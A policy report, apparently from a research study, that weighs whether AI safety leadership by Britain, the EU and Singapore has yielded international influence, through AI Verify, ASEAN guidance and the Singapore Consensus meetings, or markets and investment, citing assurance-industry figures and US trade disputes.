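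Britain has made some progress towards agreement. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, promised in April that best practice on testing models would follow in July. The network of AI institutes met that deadline, completing its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A small group of specialists can move faster than SC 42, but China is not a member of the network and no one has to follow its guidance. The group has also dropped "safety" from its name and now calls itself a network for measurement, evaluation and science, which presumably made it easier for the United States to stay.

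*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, compares formal risk management standards with the informal safety frameworks that AI companies write. It finds that the standards are systematic but often abstract, were not designed for frontier AI and change too slowly. The frameworks deal with the right dangers but vary from company to company. It recommends combining the two, and says that NIST's generative AI profile and the EU's Code of Practice already draw on both indirectly.

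AISI is well placed to help with this, since it knows the companies' practices and has the engineers to write them down precisely. The result may have some legal effect even without an ISO vote. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they take account of national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the leading developers accepted AISI's methods as best practice, Californian law would require them to address those methods, even though Britain has no such law. But the companies would still have a large say in what counted as consensus, and could leave out whatever they found too expensive.

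## What has Singapore gained?

Singapore has gained most in Southeast Asia, where the regional guide on AI follows Singapore's text. It also hosts meetings that attract safety researchers from the United States and China. Its testing tools have brought it less, because no foreign regulator appears to accept their results in place of its own requirements.

### Frameworks instead of an AI law

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2019. It added a framework for generative AI in 2024 and one for AI agents in January 2026. *Singapore refreshes AI strategy to support industrial-scale deployment* (Galvez, 2026) reported updates to the agent framework only four months later. All three frameworks are voluntary.

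In *Governing intelligence*, Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) call this "quasi-regulation", meaning the government tries to influence companies without passing a law. They think the Davos launch was partly an advertisement that Singapore was open for business.

Voluntary rules probably have more force in Singapore than they would elsewhere, because the government can quickly pass binding ones. Lim notes in *Assurance as Infrastructure* that Parliament took about five weeks in late 2024 to ban deepfakes of candidates in election advertising. Laws on data protection, cybersecurity and online safety already cover many of the harms AI can cause. A government that copied only the voluntary framework would get the weaker part of the system. Allen and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in other countries.

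Singapore also has little choice but to compete on something other than spending. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), the minister for digital development said that Singapore could not afford to "outspend the world's biggest spenders on AI" and would not try. She presented safety as part of what Singapore has to offer instead.

### What AI Verify tests, and what a company receives

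AI Verify is a free toolkit that companies use to test their own AI systems. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's digital regulator, launched it in 2022. In June 2023 the government made the code public and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop it. The foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists Amazon's cloud business, Google, IBM and Microsoft among the leading members.

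The first part of AI Verify is a questionnaire. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 106 checks under 11 principles, which fall into five groups:

| Group | Checks | Example of what a company should do |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparency** | 15 | Tell users how it uses their personal data |
| **Explaining and reproducing decisions** | 11 | Keep a log of what the system decided |
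| **Safety, security and robustness** | 41 | Identify the risks it can't remove and decide whether to tolerate them |
| **Fairness and data** | 10 | Choose a measure of fairness that suits the system's purpose |
| **Accountability, human oversight and benefit to society** | 29 | Make somebody responsible for the system |

The company answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each check. A "yes" means that it has evidence, such as an internal policy document.

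The second part is a set of software tests. According to the foundation's *How it works*, the company loads its model and some test data, and the toolkit examines how the model behaves without looking inside it. For AI that sorts or predicts, the standard tests check which factors drive the predictions, whether accuracy holds up when the data changes slightly, and whether errors are more common for some groups than for others. The questionnaire has covered generative AI since May 2025, but chatbots need different software tests, which Singapore offers through another toolkit, Project Moonshot.

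At the end, the company receives a report. The foundation has published a 71-page sample, *Summary Report Binary Classification Model for Credit Risk* (2023), about an invented company's model for predicting which borrowers will default. Of the 85 checks in the version used then, the company answered "yes" to 32, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. The model was right 50% of the time on the original test data and 26% of the time after the software slightly altered the data. It based its predictions on eight factors, including age, gender and race.

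A real lender with results like these should be worried, but it would still have a complete AI Verify report, because the toolkit gives no pass or fail mark. MDDI's *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* stated in 2022 that AI Verify did not define ethical standards or guarantee that a system was free from risk or bias. The report is useful to a company that wants to find its own weaknesses, but a customer who hears only that a lender "used AI Verify" learns very little about whether its loans are fair.

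It is also unclear how many companies use AI Verify. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* reports that more than 50 companies, including Dell, Hitachi and IBM, showed interest in the 2022 pilot, but this does not show that they finished the tests or changed a product because of them. Some of the best-known companies associated with AI Verify also helped to develop it, so their involvement is weak evidence that it has persuaded others.

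Newer programmes address the problem of companies assessing their own AI systems. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox pairs specialist testers with companies that use generative AI. TechNode Global reported that an earlier pilot found that the risks often depend on the industry, language and culture in which a company uses the system. In May 2026 Teo announced a scheme to accredit independent testers, because companies ask whom they can trust. Accreditation should make test results more credible in Singapore, but other countries would have to decide for themselves whether to trust those testers.

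### Does one test satisfy several regulators?

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. Singapore has crosswalks between AI Verify and three outside documents: NIST's risk management framework (October 2023), ISO/IEC 42001 (June 2024) and NIST's generative AI profile (May 2025). A company that has written a policy for one framework can look up where that policy would help with another, which saves paperwork.

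No regulator has to accept a crosswalk. The investor Chris Chen therefore overstated AI Verify's value when he wrote, in an opinion article for Asia Times, that a company using it gains credibility with Singaporean, American and European regulators "in a single audit pass".

In the US, NIST writes voluntary guidance and doesn't regulate AI companies. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* warns that listing a crosswalk does not mean that NIST endorses the other framework, or that either framework fully covers the other. The Texas law favours companies that follow NIST's generative AI profile, but a company would still have to show that it had followed that profile.

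In Europe, a company has to meet the AI Act's own requirements. Following a harmonised standard would give it a presumption of compliance, but AI Verify isn't one. It also doesn't lead to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which requires an outside auditor.

The matching is also quite loose. IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) matches a single AI Verify check on accountability, alone or with other checks, to 19 actions in NIST's profile. Answering "yes" to that check can hardly show that a company has done all 19. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* notes that the 2023 crosswalk left out AI Verify's software tests because NIST's framework has no toolkit to match them with.

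With legal recognition, an American agency, for example, would accept a test done in Singapore instead of requiring another. According to Lim, the two countries were still working towards mutual recognition in August 2026. He considers mutual recognition essential to Singapore's approach because assurance is "worth little if no one else honours it".

The crosswalks did bring Singapore some diplomatic benefit. The first was the only joint mapping either government had then completed with another, according to MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*. It gave Singaporean officials a working relationship with NIST, whose framework had spread furthest. But NIST also lists crosswalks from Japan and South Korea, and it names IMDA alone as the provider of Singapore's 2025 crosswalk. In each of its crosswalks, Singapore matched its tool to a text somebody else had written, which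 is sensible for a country with a small market but shows it adapting more than leading.

### The Southeast Asian guide

Singapore has a much better claim to have influenced the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which published its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in early 2024. Allen and colleagues see Singapore's influence in the guide, and its headings support their view. It arranges its advice under the same four headings as Singapore's Model Framework: internal governance, the level of human involvement in decisions, operations management, and communication with stakeholders.

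Singapore also chairs ASEAN's working group on AI governance, which has since extended the guide to generative AI. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by IMDA officials, describes the group as the contact point for partners such as the United States, Japan and the World Bank. So Singapore wrote an early text, led the group that worked on the regional version and now has a say in what follows. Britain similarly turned its cybersecurity code into a European standard.

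The guide's effect on conduct is harder to see, because nobody has to follow it and agreeing to it required very little of Singapore's neighbours. Singapore supplied the region's shared vocabulary, but it has not persuaded every neighbour that voluntary rules are enough. Vietnam, an ASEAN member, passed a binding AI law in December 2025, less than two years after the guide came out. According to *Using artificial intelligence to build a world-leading science and research ecosystem* (Forbes, Brimble and Zaid, 2026), Vietnam is also among the countries to which Singapore gives training and support.

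Singapore's expertise probably explains much of its success here, and few of its neighbours had a detailed framework of their own to propose. But Forbes and colleagues warn that the size of Singapore's lead raises concerns about fairness within the region. A guide written with Singapore's banks and ministries in mind may not suit a country with few people to carry it out.

ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which was due for signature in late 2026, could be a stronger test. It mainly concerns digital trade, and its AI provisions are non-binding. Lim thinks it could still help countries accept one another's AI tests if the final text extends that far. If it does, Singapore's testers could have their results accepted in other member countries, which the guide did not provide for.

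### American and Chinese researchers in one room

In April 2025, two months after the Paris summit, Singapore gathered more than 100 AI experts to agree on what safety researchers should work on. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), sorts the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release.

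Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped organise and write it, told Kroet that Paris had left a false impression that people disagreed about AI safety, and that Singapore had been "clever" to show otherwise. He is not a neutral judge of his own project, but the timing was good because researchers who wanted to discuss severe risks needed a new venue after Paris.

Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, which led to Casper and Mindermann (2026), *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The lists of contributors show who took part:

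| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Countries represented** | 11 | 13 |
| **American AI developers** | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| **Large Chinese technology companies** | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei |
| **Chinese research institutes** | Include the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Include Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, which belongs to the industry ministry |
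| **US federal agencies** | None | None |
| **Other public bodies** | Include the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU AI Office | The same four, and India's IT ministry |

The arrival of the Chinese companies is the best sign that the meeting's standing has grown. They build some of the world's most capable open-weight models. Such models are a priority in the 2026 document because users can remove their safeguards. Few other forums include both Huawei and OpenAI in discussions of safety.

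The contributors took part as individuals, although Kroet's phrase "leaders from 11 countries" makes the first meeting sound like a summit. No US federal agency appears on either list, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has committed to anything by letting its citizens attend. This informality is probably why the meetings work, since a Huawei engineer and an American professor can agree on test methods without approval from either government.

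The 2026 meeting added a fourth area of research, on how societies can withstand AI failures and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. It also produced a companion report on managing AI agents, with ten principles such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure humans can interrupt it. The principles are closer to instructions a company could follow, though they are still voluntary.

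There is less evidence of what the Consensus has changed. Teo said she was encouraged by "offers of funding" for the research it prioritised, but she gave no amounts. The Consensus drew on Bengio's scientific report and on research agendas that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, NIST and Britain's AISI had already published, so a laboratory that now works on one of the listed problems may have planned to do so anyway.

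American and Chinese scientists were also already talking before Singapore's 2025 meeting. Bengio, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, who all helped plan it, had been holding talks since October 2023 in a separate series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Singapore added government backing and invited a wider group.

The bigger limitation is that both documents leave out policy. Yang objects that defining "safety" or "risk" requires political and cultural judgements. China's rules on generative AI, for instance, require it to uphold "core socialist values".

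Casper and Mindermann write in the 2026 document that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If they are right, the Consensus excludes some of the most urgent questions. Singapore might lose some of its guests if it tried to include those questions, so it probably has to keep the scope narrow to have both sides there.

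### Joint tests and a standard for generative AI

Singapore has had some say over what other governments' AI institutes test. It announced safety initiatives with foreign agencies at the Paris summit in 2025, according to Forbes and colleagues. One was a joint test that Singapore and Japan led within the international network of institutes. Testers tried models in ten languages, including Malay, Farsi and Kiswahili, and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. In a later exercise on AI agents, Singapore's institute led testing on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain's led on cyberattacks.

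Singapore has an obvious interest in testing AI in different languages, since its people speak several and its neighbours speak many more. American and British testers might otherwise have paid less attention to the subject. Getting other institutes to spend staff time on it is agenda-setting on a small scale. It would matter more if developers then improved their safeguards in those languages, but there is little evidence yet on whether they have.

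Singapore has also run its own regional challenge, in which people tried to make advanced models produce harmful answers about local cultures. Participants came from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam, China, India, Japan and South Korea. The challenge was another way to include China, which is outside the network of institutes.

Singapore said from the start that it wanted AI Verify to contribute to international work on formal standards. In July 2026, Minister Josephine Teo told a UN meeting that Singapore was working with ISO and IEC to standardise how people test generative AI (Teo, *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue*). Testing is a promising subject for a small country because almost everyone needs a way to test chatbots and no large state has much reason to oppose one. Singapore also has several years of practical experience to offer.

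The partnership is a start, but Singapore will have gained influence over standards only if the committee publishes a standard that contains Singapore's methods and laboratories elsewhere use it. Singapore's pilot suggests that such a standard would have limits. If risks depend on industry, language and culture, a single set of test questions will miss many of them, so the standard may have to describe how to design a test and leave much of the content to each tester.

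The evidence that Singapore has influenced AI standards is weaker than it looks. The AI Verify Foundation quotes Wael William Diab, the chair of SC 42, praising the crosswalk with ISO/IEC 42001 as a sign of Singapore's "strong support" for harmonisation. He was thanking Singapore for supporting his committee's standard, which doesn't show that Singapore shaped it. Chen credits Singapore with leading India to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, but national bodies routinely adopt ISO standards, and he gives no evidence that India was following Singapore.

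### Small friends and large ones

Singapore also seeks influence by working with even less influential countries. It launched the AI Playbook for Small States with Rwanda in 2024. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025) describes the playbook as a compilation of AI strategies from members of the Forum of Small States. Teo argues that small countries can influence international norms together even if none can shape AI development alone.

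The playbook gives Singapore a reason to speak for more than its own interests, which is useful at the UN, where each member has one vote. But sharing strategies doesn't commit the forum's members to common positions, and it isn't clear that any of them changed a policy because of the playbook. Singapore is also an unusual representative, because most small states don't have its money, its engineers or a digital regulator that can build a testing toolkit.

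The forum can't protect Singapore from its dependence on the two largest AI powers. Teo warned that countries may come to rely on AI systems they do not control and "cannot fully inspect". GovInsider's *In a two-horse AI race, not hitching a ride is the way* makes the same point more bluntly, citing the US government's 2026 decision to deny foreigners access to Anthropic's latest models. Like AISI's staff, Singapore's testers need the goodwill of foreign developers and their governments.

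Singapore's role as host depends on the same goodwill. It has kept good relations with the United States and China, and technology companies from both operate there. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes conditions that make a neutral host more valuable but neutrality harder to maintain. If Washington objected to Huawei's presence at the next meeting, Singapore would have to choose between losing the Chinese companies and risking its access to American models.

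## Has safety leadership opened markets or drawn investment?

There is little evidence that safety leadership has done much to open markets or draw investment. Britain has a sizeable AI assurance industry, but consultants counted its 12,500 jobs when AISI was only a few months old. The EU hoped that trustworthy AI would sell better, but nobody has shown that it does. Singapore has put AI clauses into its trade agreements, but other countries have not agreed to accept its AI tests. The United States has put heavy trade pressure on Britain and the EU over their digital rules, though rarely over AI safety.

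### Did AISI and Bletchley create 12,500 jobs?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that an "organic ecosystem" emerged around AISI and the Bletchley summit, creating 12,500 jobs and adding more than £1 billion a year to the economy. Both numbers come from *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study by Britain's science department, DSIT. The study doesn't credit AISI or the summit with creating the industry.

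For DSIT, the consultancy Frontier Economics estimated how many firms supplied AI assurance in the UK. It found 524, with 12,572 employees and a gross value added (GVA) of £1.01 billion. GVA is roughly a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. The 524 were:

- 225 AI developers;
- 182 diversified firms, which sell assurance alongside other things;
- 84 specialists, whose core business is assurance;
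- 33 companies that use AI and do their assurance in-house.

The specialists produced £0.36 billion of the total, so nearly two-thirds came from companies with another main business.

The biggest problem with the claim about AISI is the timing. According to Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement website, Frontier had a contract for research on AI assurance from 29 November 2023 to 22 March 2024. The contract was very likely for the same study, which Imperial College London dates to May 2024. AISI was founded in November 2023, so it could hardly have created 12,500 jobs by the following spring.

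The organisations Cavanaugh and Camilleri give as examples are also older than the summit. Faculty dates from 2014, the Centre for the Governance of AI from 2018 and Apollo Research from the spring of 2023. DSIT's figures exclude non-profits, so the Centre for the Governance of AI isn't among the 524 firms.

It is less clear how many of the 524 firms existed before 2023. A government study from that year found only 17 specialists, and DSIT took the rise to 84 as a sign of rapid growth. Some of the extra 67 may be older firms that the 2023 study missed. Even if all 67 were new, they would make up only 13% of the industry. DSIT's main report gives no founding dates for the others, but many of the developers and diversified firms presumably already existed and added assurance to what they sold.

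Many of the industry's firms may also be based outside Britain. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the number of firms at 524 in its foreword, then refers to "161 UK-based assurance firms" without explaining the difference. If both numbers are right, more than two-thirds of the firms are based abroad and operate in Britain.

DSIT did find that Britain's industry was larger, relative to the economy, than its counterparts in the United States, Germany and France. Britain might owe some of this to its early interest in AI safety. But it also has unusually large financial and professional services industries, which employ a lot of auditors and consultants and buy a lot of their work.

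### Will it be worth £20 billion by 2030?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the roadmap for a forecast of nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, but the roadmap's forecast is for 2035. The earlier date may come from *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a think-tank briefing that gives a similar figure for 2030.

| Forecast | Amount | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **DSIT, 2024** | £6.53 billion GVA by 2035 | The market keeps growing as it did over the previous five years |
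| **UK government roadmap, 2025** | Over £18.8 billion GVA by 2035 | Barriers to widespread AI adoption are gone |
| **Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024** | About £18 billion in revenue by 2030 | Britain wins 8.5% of a $276 billion world market |

The five-year difference matters a lot. To get from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion in 2035, the industry would have to grow by

$$\left(\frac{18.8}{1.01}\right)^{1/11} - 1 \approx 30\%$$

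a year, which is already very fast. Getting there by 2030 would take about 63% a year.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways took the $276 billion from Juniper Ventures, an investment firm, and the 8.5% from Britain's share of the cybersecurity market in 2022. They admitted that the return was hard to predict. Juniper put the world market at $1.6 billion in 2023, so it would have to more than double every year for seven years to reach $276 billion. DSIT's figure for Britain alone, a year later, is about $1.3 billion. The two figures must cover different things, and Juniper's definition does include technologies that don't exist yet.

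DSIT's original forecast is the most believable because it only extends an existing trend of about 18% growth a year. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* argues that the industry could reach the forecast size even if many of the current barriers remain. But the trend is based on five years of growth, nearly all of it before the Bletchley summit, so if the forecast comes true, the industry will be about as large as it was already on course to be.

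Nobody seems to have published a newer count. The trade body techUK was still using the 2024 figures in 2026, in *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*.

### Can British firms sell assurance abroad?

None of these figures measures exports, which matter more for market access. A British firm that tests an AI system for a hospital in Leeds creates British jobs but doesn't open a foreign market.

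The most valuable concession would come from the EU. Under Article 39 of the AI Act, the EU can authorise foreign assessors to check high-risk systems if their country has a suitable agreement with it. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wanted Britain to seek this recognition. The EU–UK trade agreement of 2020 doesn't provide it, and there is no sign that Britain has obtained it for AI since. British assessors can instead set up inside the EU, as BSI did in the Netherlands to keep certifying medical devices after Brexit, but this moves some of the jobs there.

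A second route is certification against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) is piloting accreditation for the firms that issue these certificates. Accreditation bodies in many countries accept one another's work, so a certificate from a UKAS-accredited firm should get some recognition abroad. The UK government expects this kind of accreditation to help British firms reach foreign markets.

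Foreign customers would currently find it hard to tell which British firms are good, and the government admits that the quality of what they sell is unclear. It cites World Privacy Forum research that found that 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or used faulty measures. The government's response is a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, an £11 million fund for new methods and, later, perhaps a professional register. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways had asked for £50 million in prizes and similar incentives, plus £10 million from AISI's budget for seed grants.

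They also wanted mandatory standards within three years because firms buy more assurance when they have rules to comply with, much as emissions rules led to investment in climate technology. Britain has put off such a law. According to DSIT, British buyers of assurance have increasingly looked to foreign laws, such as the EU AI Act and New York City's rules on bias audits. So other governments' regulation may be helping British assurance firms more than Britain's own leadership on safety is, and the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules probably lost them some business.

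### Why did AI companies expand in London?

The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* found that Anthropic and OpenAI had some of the largest percentage increases in British AI employment since 2023, though from a very small base. Amazon, Google DeepMind, IBM and Meta added the most jobs.

Safety policy probably doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic first came to London. Both had announced offices there by June 2023, five months before the Bletchley summit and the founding of AISI. British AI employment was also growing quickly by then. It rose from just over 50,000 in 2022, according to Economics Observatory's *The rise of artificial intelligence*, to about 64,500 in 2023 and 86,139 in 2024, increases of nearly 30% and 34%. The summit took place near the end of 2023, so this growth didn't start with it.

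Talent is a better explanation than safety leadership for why AI companies open offices in London. Google DeepMind has been there since 2010, and a rival that wants to hire its researchers has a reason to open an office nearby. OpenAI stressed the city's talent when it announced its own office.

Tax is a weaker explanation for why AI companies chose London. Britain raised its main corporation tax rate from 19% to 25% in April 2023, though it also made one of its research tax credits more generous. OpenAI and Anthropic opened offices in Dublin, where the rate is much lower, and a company that cared mainly about tax would have had little reason to put researchers in London as well.

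Policy may still have helped them stay and grow. Companies that work with AISI benefit from having staff near it, and AISI's presence may persuade some safety researchers to live in London. But in a single speech, Sunak both offered safety expertise and promised not to rush into regulation, so even a company that came because of British policy might have come for the light regulation rather than the safety expertise.

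The largest investment announcement came in September 2025, when Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave pledged a combined £31 billion, mostly for data centres and other AI infrastructure. It had little to do with safety, since data centres need land, electricity and planning permission, none of which AISI can supply. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that companies have since abandoned some of the pledges, and links to a report that OpenAI had pulled out.

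### Does trustworthy AI sell better?

In 2019 the European Commission hoped that a reputation for ethical and secure products would give European firms an edge. That edge is hard to gain within Europe, because the AI Act applies equally to American firms that sell there. It would have to come from markets outside Europe, where rivals can ignore the Act and customers would have to prefer the European product anyway.

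There is little evidence that customers would pay more for safer AI. DSIT's study included a survey of 1,347 business leaders and focus groups with 35 members of the public. It found that most companies that buy assurance do so to protect their reputation, and that companies can't clearly tell from consumers' purchases which AI risks consumers care about. People in the focus groups judged technology by shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a certification mark. A European certification mark might therefore help, but a preference for familiar brands is more likely to help Google or Microsoft.

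In a separate study for the British government, summarised in Frontier Economics' *AI regulation*, consultants modelled the effects of different regulatory systems. They concluded that greater consumer trust could offset part of the cost of regulation. This gives some support to the Commission's theory, though the result comes from a model of the British market rather than from actual sales.

The best sign of demand for certified AI is that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates when no law required it, presumably because they expected customers to ask for them. But these are American companies certified to an international standard, so their choice isn't evidence of demand for the European brand. It also doesn't show that buyers pay extra for certification. Procurement records of buyers choosing certified AI over a cheaper alternative could show this,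 but no such records seem to exist.

Estimates of the cost of complying with the Act vary widely. In 2021 the Commission expected the requirements to cost €6,000–7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, and checks on compliance to cost another €3,000–7,500, for a total of 5–9% of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that later published Bhatti's paper, put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers who worked on the Commission's cost study objected that the think tank had applied their highest figure far too broadly, since most AI is not high-risk and many companies already do some of what the Act requires. They were right, but a small firm that has to start from nothing can still face a large bill.

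Fixed compliance costs also weigh more heavily on small firms. Maintaining a quality management system, at €71,400 a year, would take about 7% of revenue at a firm with sales of €1 million, but less than 0.1% at a firm with sales of €100 million. The largest AI companies are mostly American, so this puts the European firms that the Commission wanted to help at a disadvantage. The Brussels Times article that describes a revival of the Brussels effect also acknowledges that poorly designed rules can burden smaller companies.

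European firms haven't behaved as if the Act were an advantage. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act's main duties for two years. Companies often complain about regulation they later live with happily, but these firms would have had less reason to ask for a delay if they had expected strict rules to win them customers.

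Investment hasn't moved to Europe either. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at about $109 billion in the United States and less than $5 billion in each European country. The gap is older than the Act, so the Act didn't create it. There is no good evidence for the Commission's theory yet, and it can't be properly tested until after December 2027, when the high-risk rules apply and companies may have harmonised standards to follow.

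### What do Singapore's trade agreements promise?

Singapore has used trade policy more directly than Britain or the EU to spread its approach to AI. In 2020 it signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement with Chile and New Zealand. The three governments agreed in its article on AI to "endeavour to promote" frameworks for trusted, safe and responsible AI, and to try to take account of internationally recognised principles. Singapore's digital economy agreements with Australia and Britain also have AI provisions.

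The first of these agreements came only a year after Singapore's Model Framework, and their language is close to Singapore's own. But a government can meet a commitment to "endeavour" without changing anything, and the clauses don't require anyone to admit a Singaporean product or accept a Singaporean test. Singapore was also a major trading hub with many trade agreements long before it worked on AI, so its partners had plenty of other reasons to sign.

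Singapore has done better with internet-connected devices such as cameras and routers. It rates their security with a label, and it agreed on mutual recognition with Finland in 2021 and Germany in 2022. A manufacturer that qualifies in Singapore or a partner country can get the other's label without repeating all the tests. The agreements were possible because the schemes drew on the same European standard, which grew out of the British code of 2018.

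AI has no equivalent so far. The device labels suggest that Singapore will need a common test standard before it gets one, so its work with ISO and IEC matters more commercially than any of the AI clauses.

It is hard to say how many assurance firms have moved to Singapore because of its policies. Lim thinks predictable regulation and trusted institutions help attract international companies, but those advantages predate AI Verify and apply to banks as much as to AI testers. Domestic demand for testing may grow. Singapore's financial regulator consulted on AI risk guidelines for banks in November 2025, and Lim expects buyers and insurers to make some voluntary guidance a requirement in practice. That would create work for testers in Singapore even if no one abroad accepted their results.

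### What happened to the US–UK technology agreement?

Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum of understanding on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology, during President Trump's state visit in September 2025. The AI part included joint research, exports of models and data centres, and work on standards. It also included plans for closer cooperation between AISI and its American counterpart, which shows that the United States wanted to use Britain's expertise in testing.

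The UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal depended on "substantive progress" in a wider trade deal from May 2025, according to ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*. The two sides already disagreed over that trade deal in May, when the US trade office said it was "disappointed" that Britain would not fully address its digital services tax (USTR's *U.S.-UK Reach Historic Trade Deal*).

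In December 2025 the United States suspended its technology agreement with Britain. Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025) cites a New York Times report that American officials were frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and restrictions on food. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) adds rules on industrial goods. AI safety was not among the complaints, and Britain had no general AI law.

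The tax is 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to companies whose revenue from these services exceeds £500 million worldwide and £25 million in the UK. It raises about £800 million a year. British ministers insisted in December that they would not negotiate away the tax or digital regulation.

By August 2026, according to reports cited by Kirkwood, Burnham's government had become willing to discuss the tax, though it would prefer to replace it with a global arrangement once one exists. Talks on the technology agreement had restarted in February, but the disputes over the tax and online safety were still unresolved in October. Some cooperation continued, and in September the two governments were due to sign agreements on combining AI, computing and fusion research, according to the Department for Energy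 Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026).

AISI's reputation did not protect Britain from a trade dispute over issues other than AI safety. This is unsurprising, because American farmers and technology companies gain little from the UK's model testing.

### Did the EU pay for its AI rules in trade?

The United States pushed much harder against EU digital rules in the summer of 2026. In June, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new digital services taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported that American lawmakers wanted an investigation of two EU laws, the Digital Markets Act on competition and the Digital Services Act on online content (*US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

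Two days later the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for steering users towards its own services. The next day Trump announced a trade investigation, predicting "a substantial TARIFF" and saying that the penalties against American companies would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). He objected to fines on companies such as Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon, and none of those fines came from the AI Act.

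EU negotiators had agreed in May to postpone the high-risk rules, so the postponement was not a concession to Trump's announcement, even though it came into force three days afterwards. Vance and other American officials had attacked European AI regulation since early 2025, which may have contributed, but the late standards and complaints from European companies were probably enough to explain the delay.

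| | Main American complaints | What the government conceded | Were AI safety rules the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK** | Digital services tax, online safety, rules on food and industrial goods | Agreed to discuss the tax, but has kept it so far | No |
| **EU** | Competition fines, content rules, digital taxes | Ruled out network fees on large websites in 2025; postponed part of the AI Act, mainly for other reasons | In speeches and complaints about the Code of Practice, but not in the tariff threats of 2026 |
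| **Singapore** | No major dispute over digital rules | Nothing known on AI | No |

Singapore has avoided this kind of dispute partly because it has neither a general AI law nor a digital services tax. It still has to adapt to the United States if it wants American recognition of its tests, but it chooses to do so and gives up little.

The EU's position could get worse. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, and most of the large developers are American. If a competition fine on Google could bring a tariff threat within a day, the first large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic might do the same. The Commission would then have to decide how much trade to risk to enforce the AI Act, and companies would learn from its decision how seriously to take the law.

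## Would these states have had the influence anyway?

These states would probably have had some influence anyway. Before any of them worked on AI safety, the EU had its market, Britain had its researchers and alliances, and Singapore was a trading hub. But these advantages don't explain why other governments' testers use British software, or why Southeast Asia's guide on AI follows Singapore's headings. Japan, France, India, China and the United States have also sought influence over AI, mostly by other means, and comparing the two groups helps show how much safety leadership added.

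### What to expect if safety leadership added nothing

| | Rival explanation | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Its market is too large to ignore | Companies follow EU rules in order to sell there, and other governments copy a rule only when that helps their exporters |
| **UK** | It has strong researchers and close ties to Washington | Similar allies, such as Canada, see new models just as early, and British influence is much the same before and after 2023 |
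| **Singapore** | Everybody already does business there | Other neutral hubs host similar meetings, and neighbours use Singapore as a venue but write their own texts |

The EU market explains most of what companies have done about the AI Act. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, call the Brussels effect "arguably incidental", though the Commission said in 2019 that it wanted to set the global standard.

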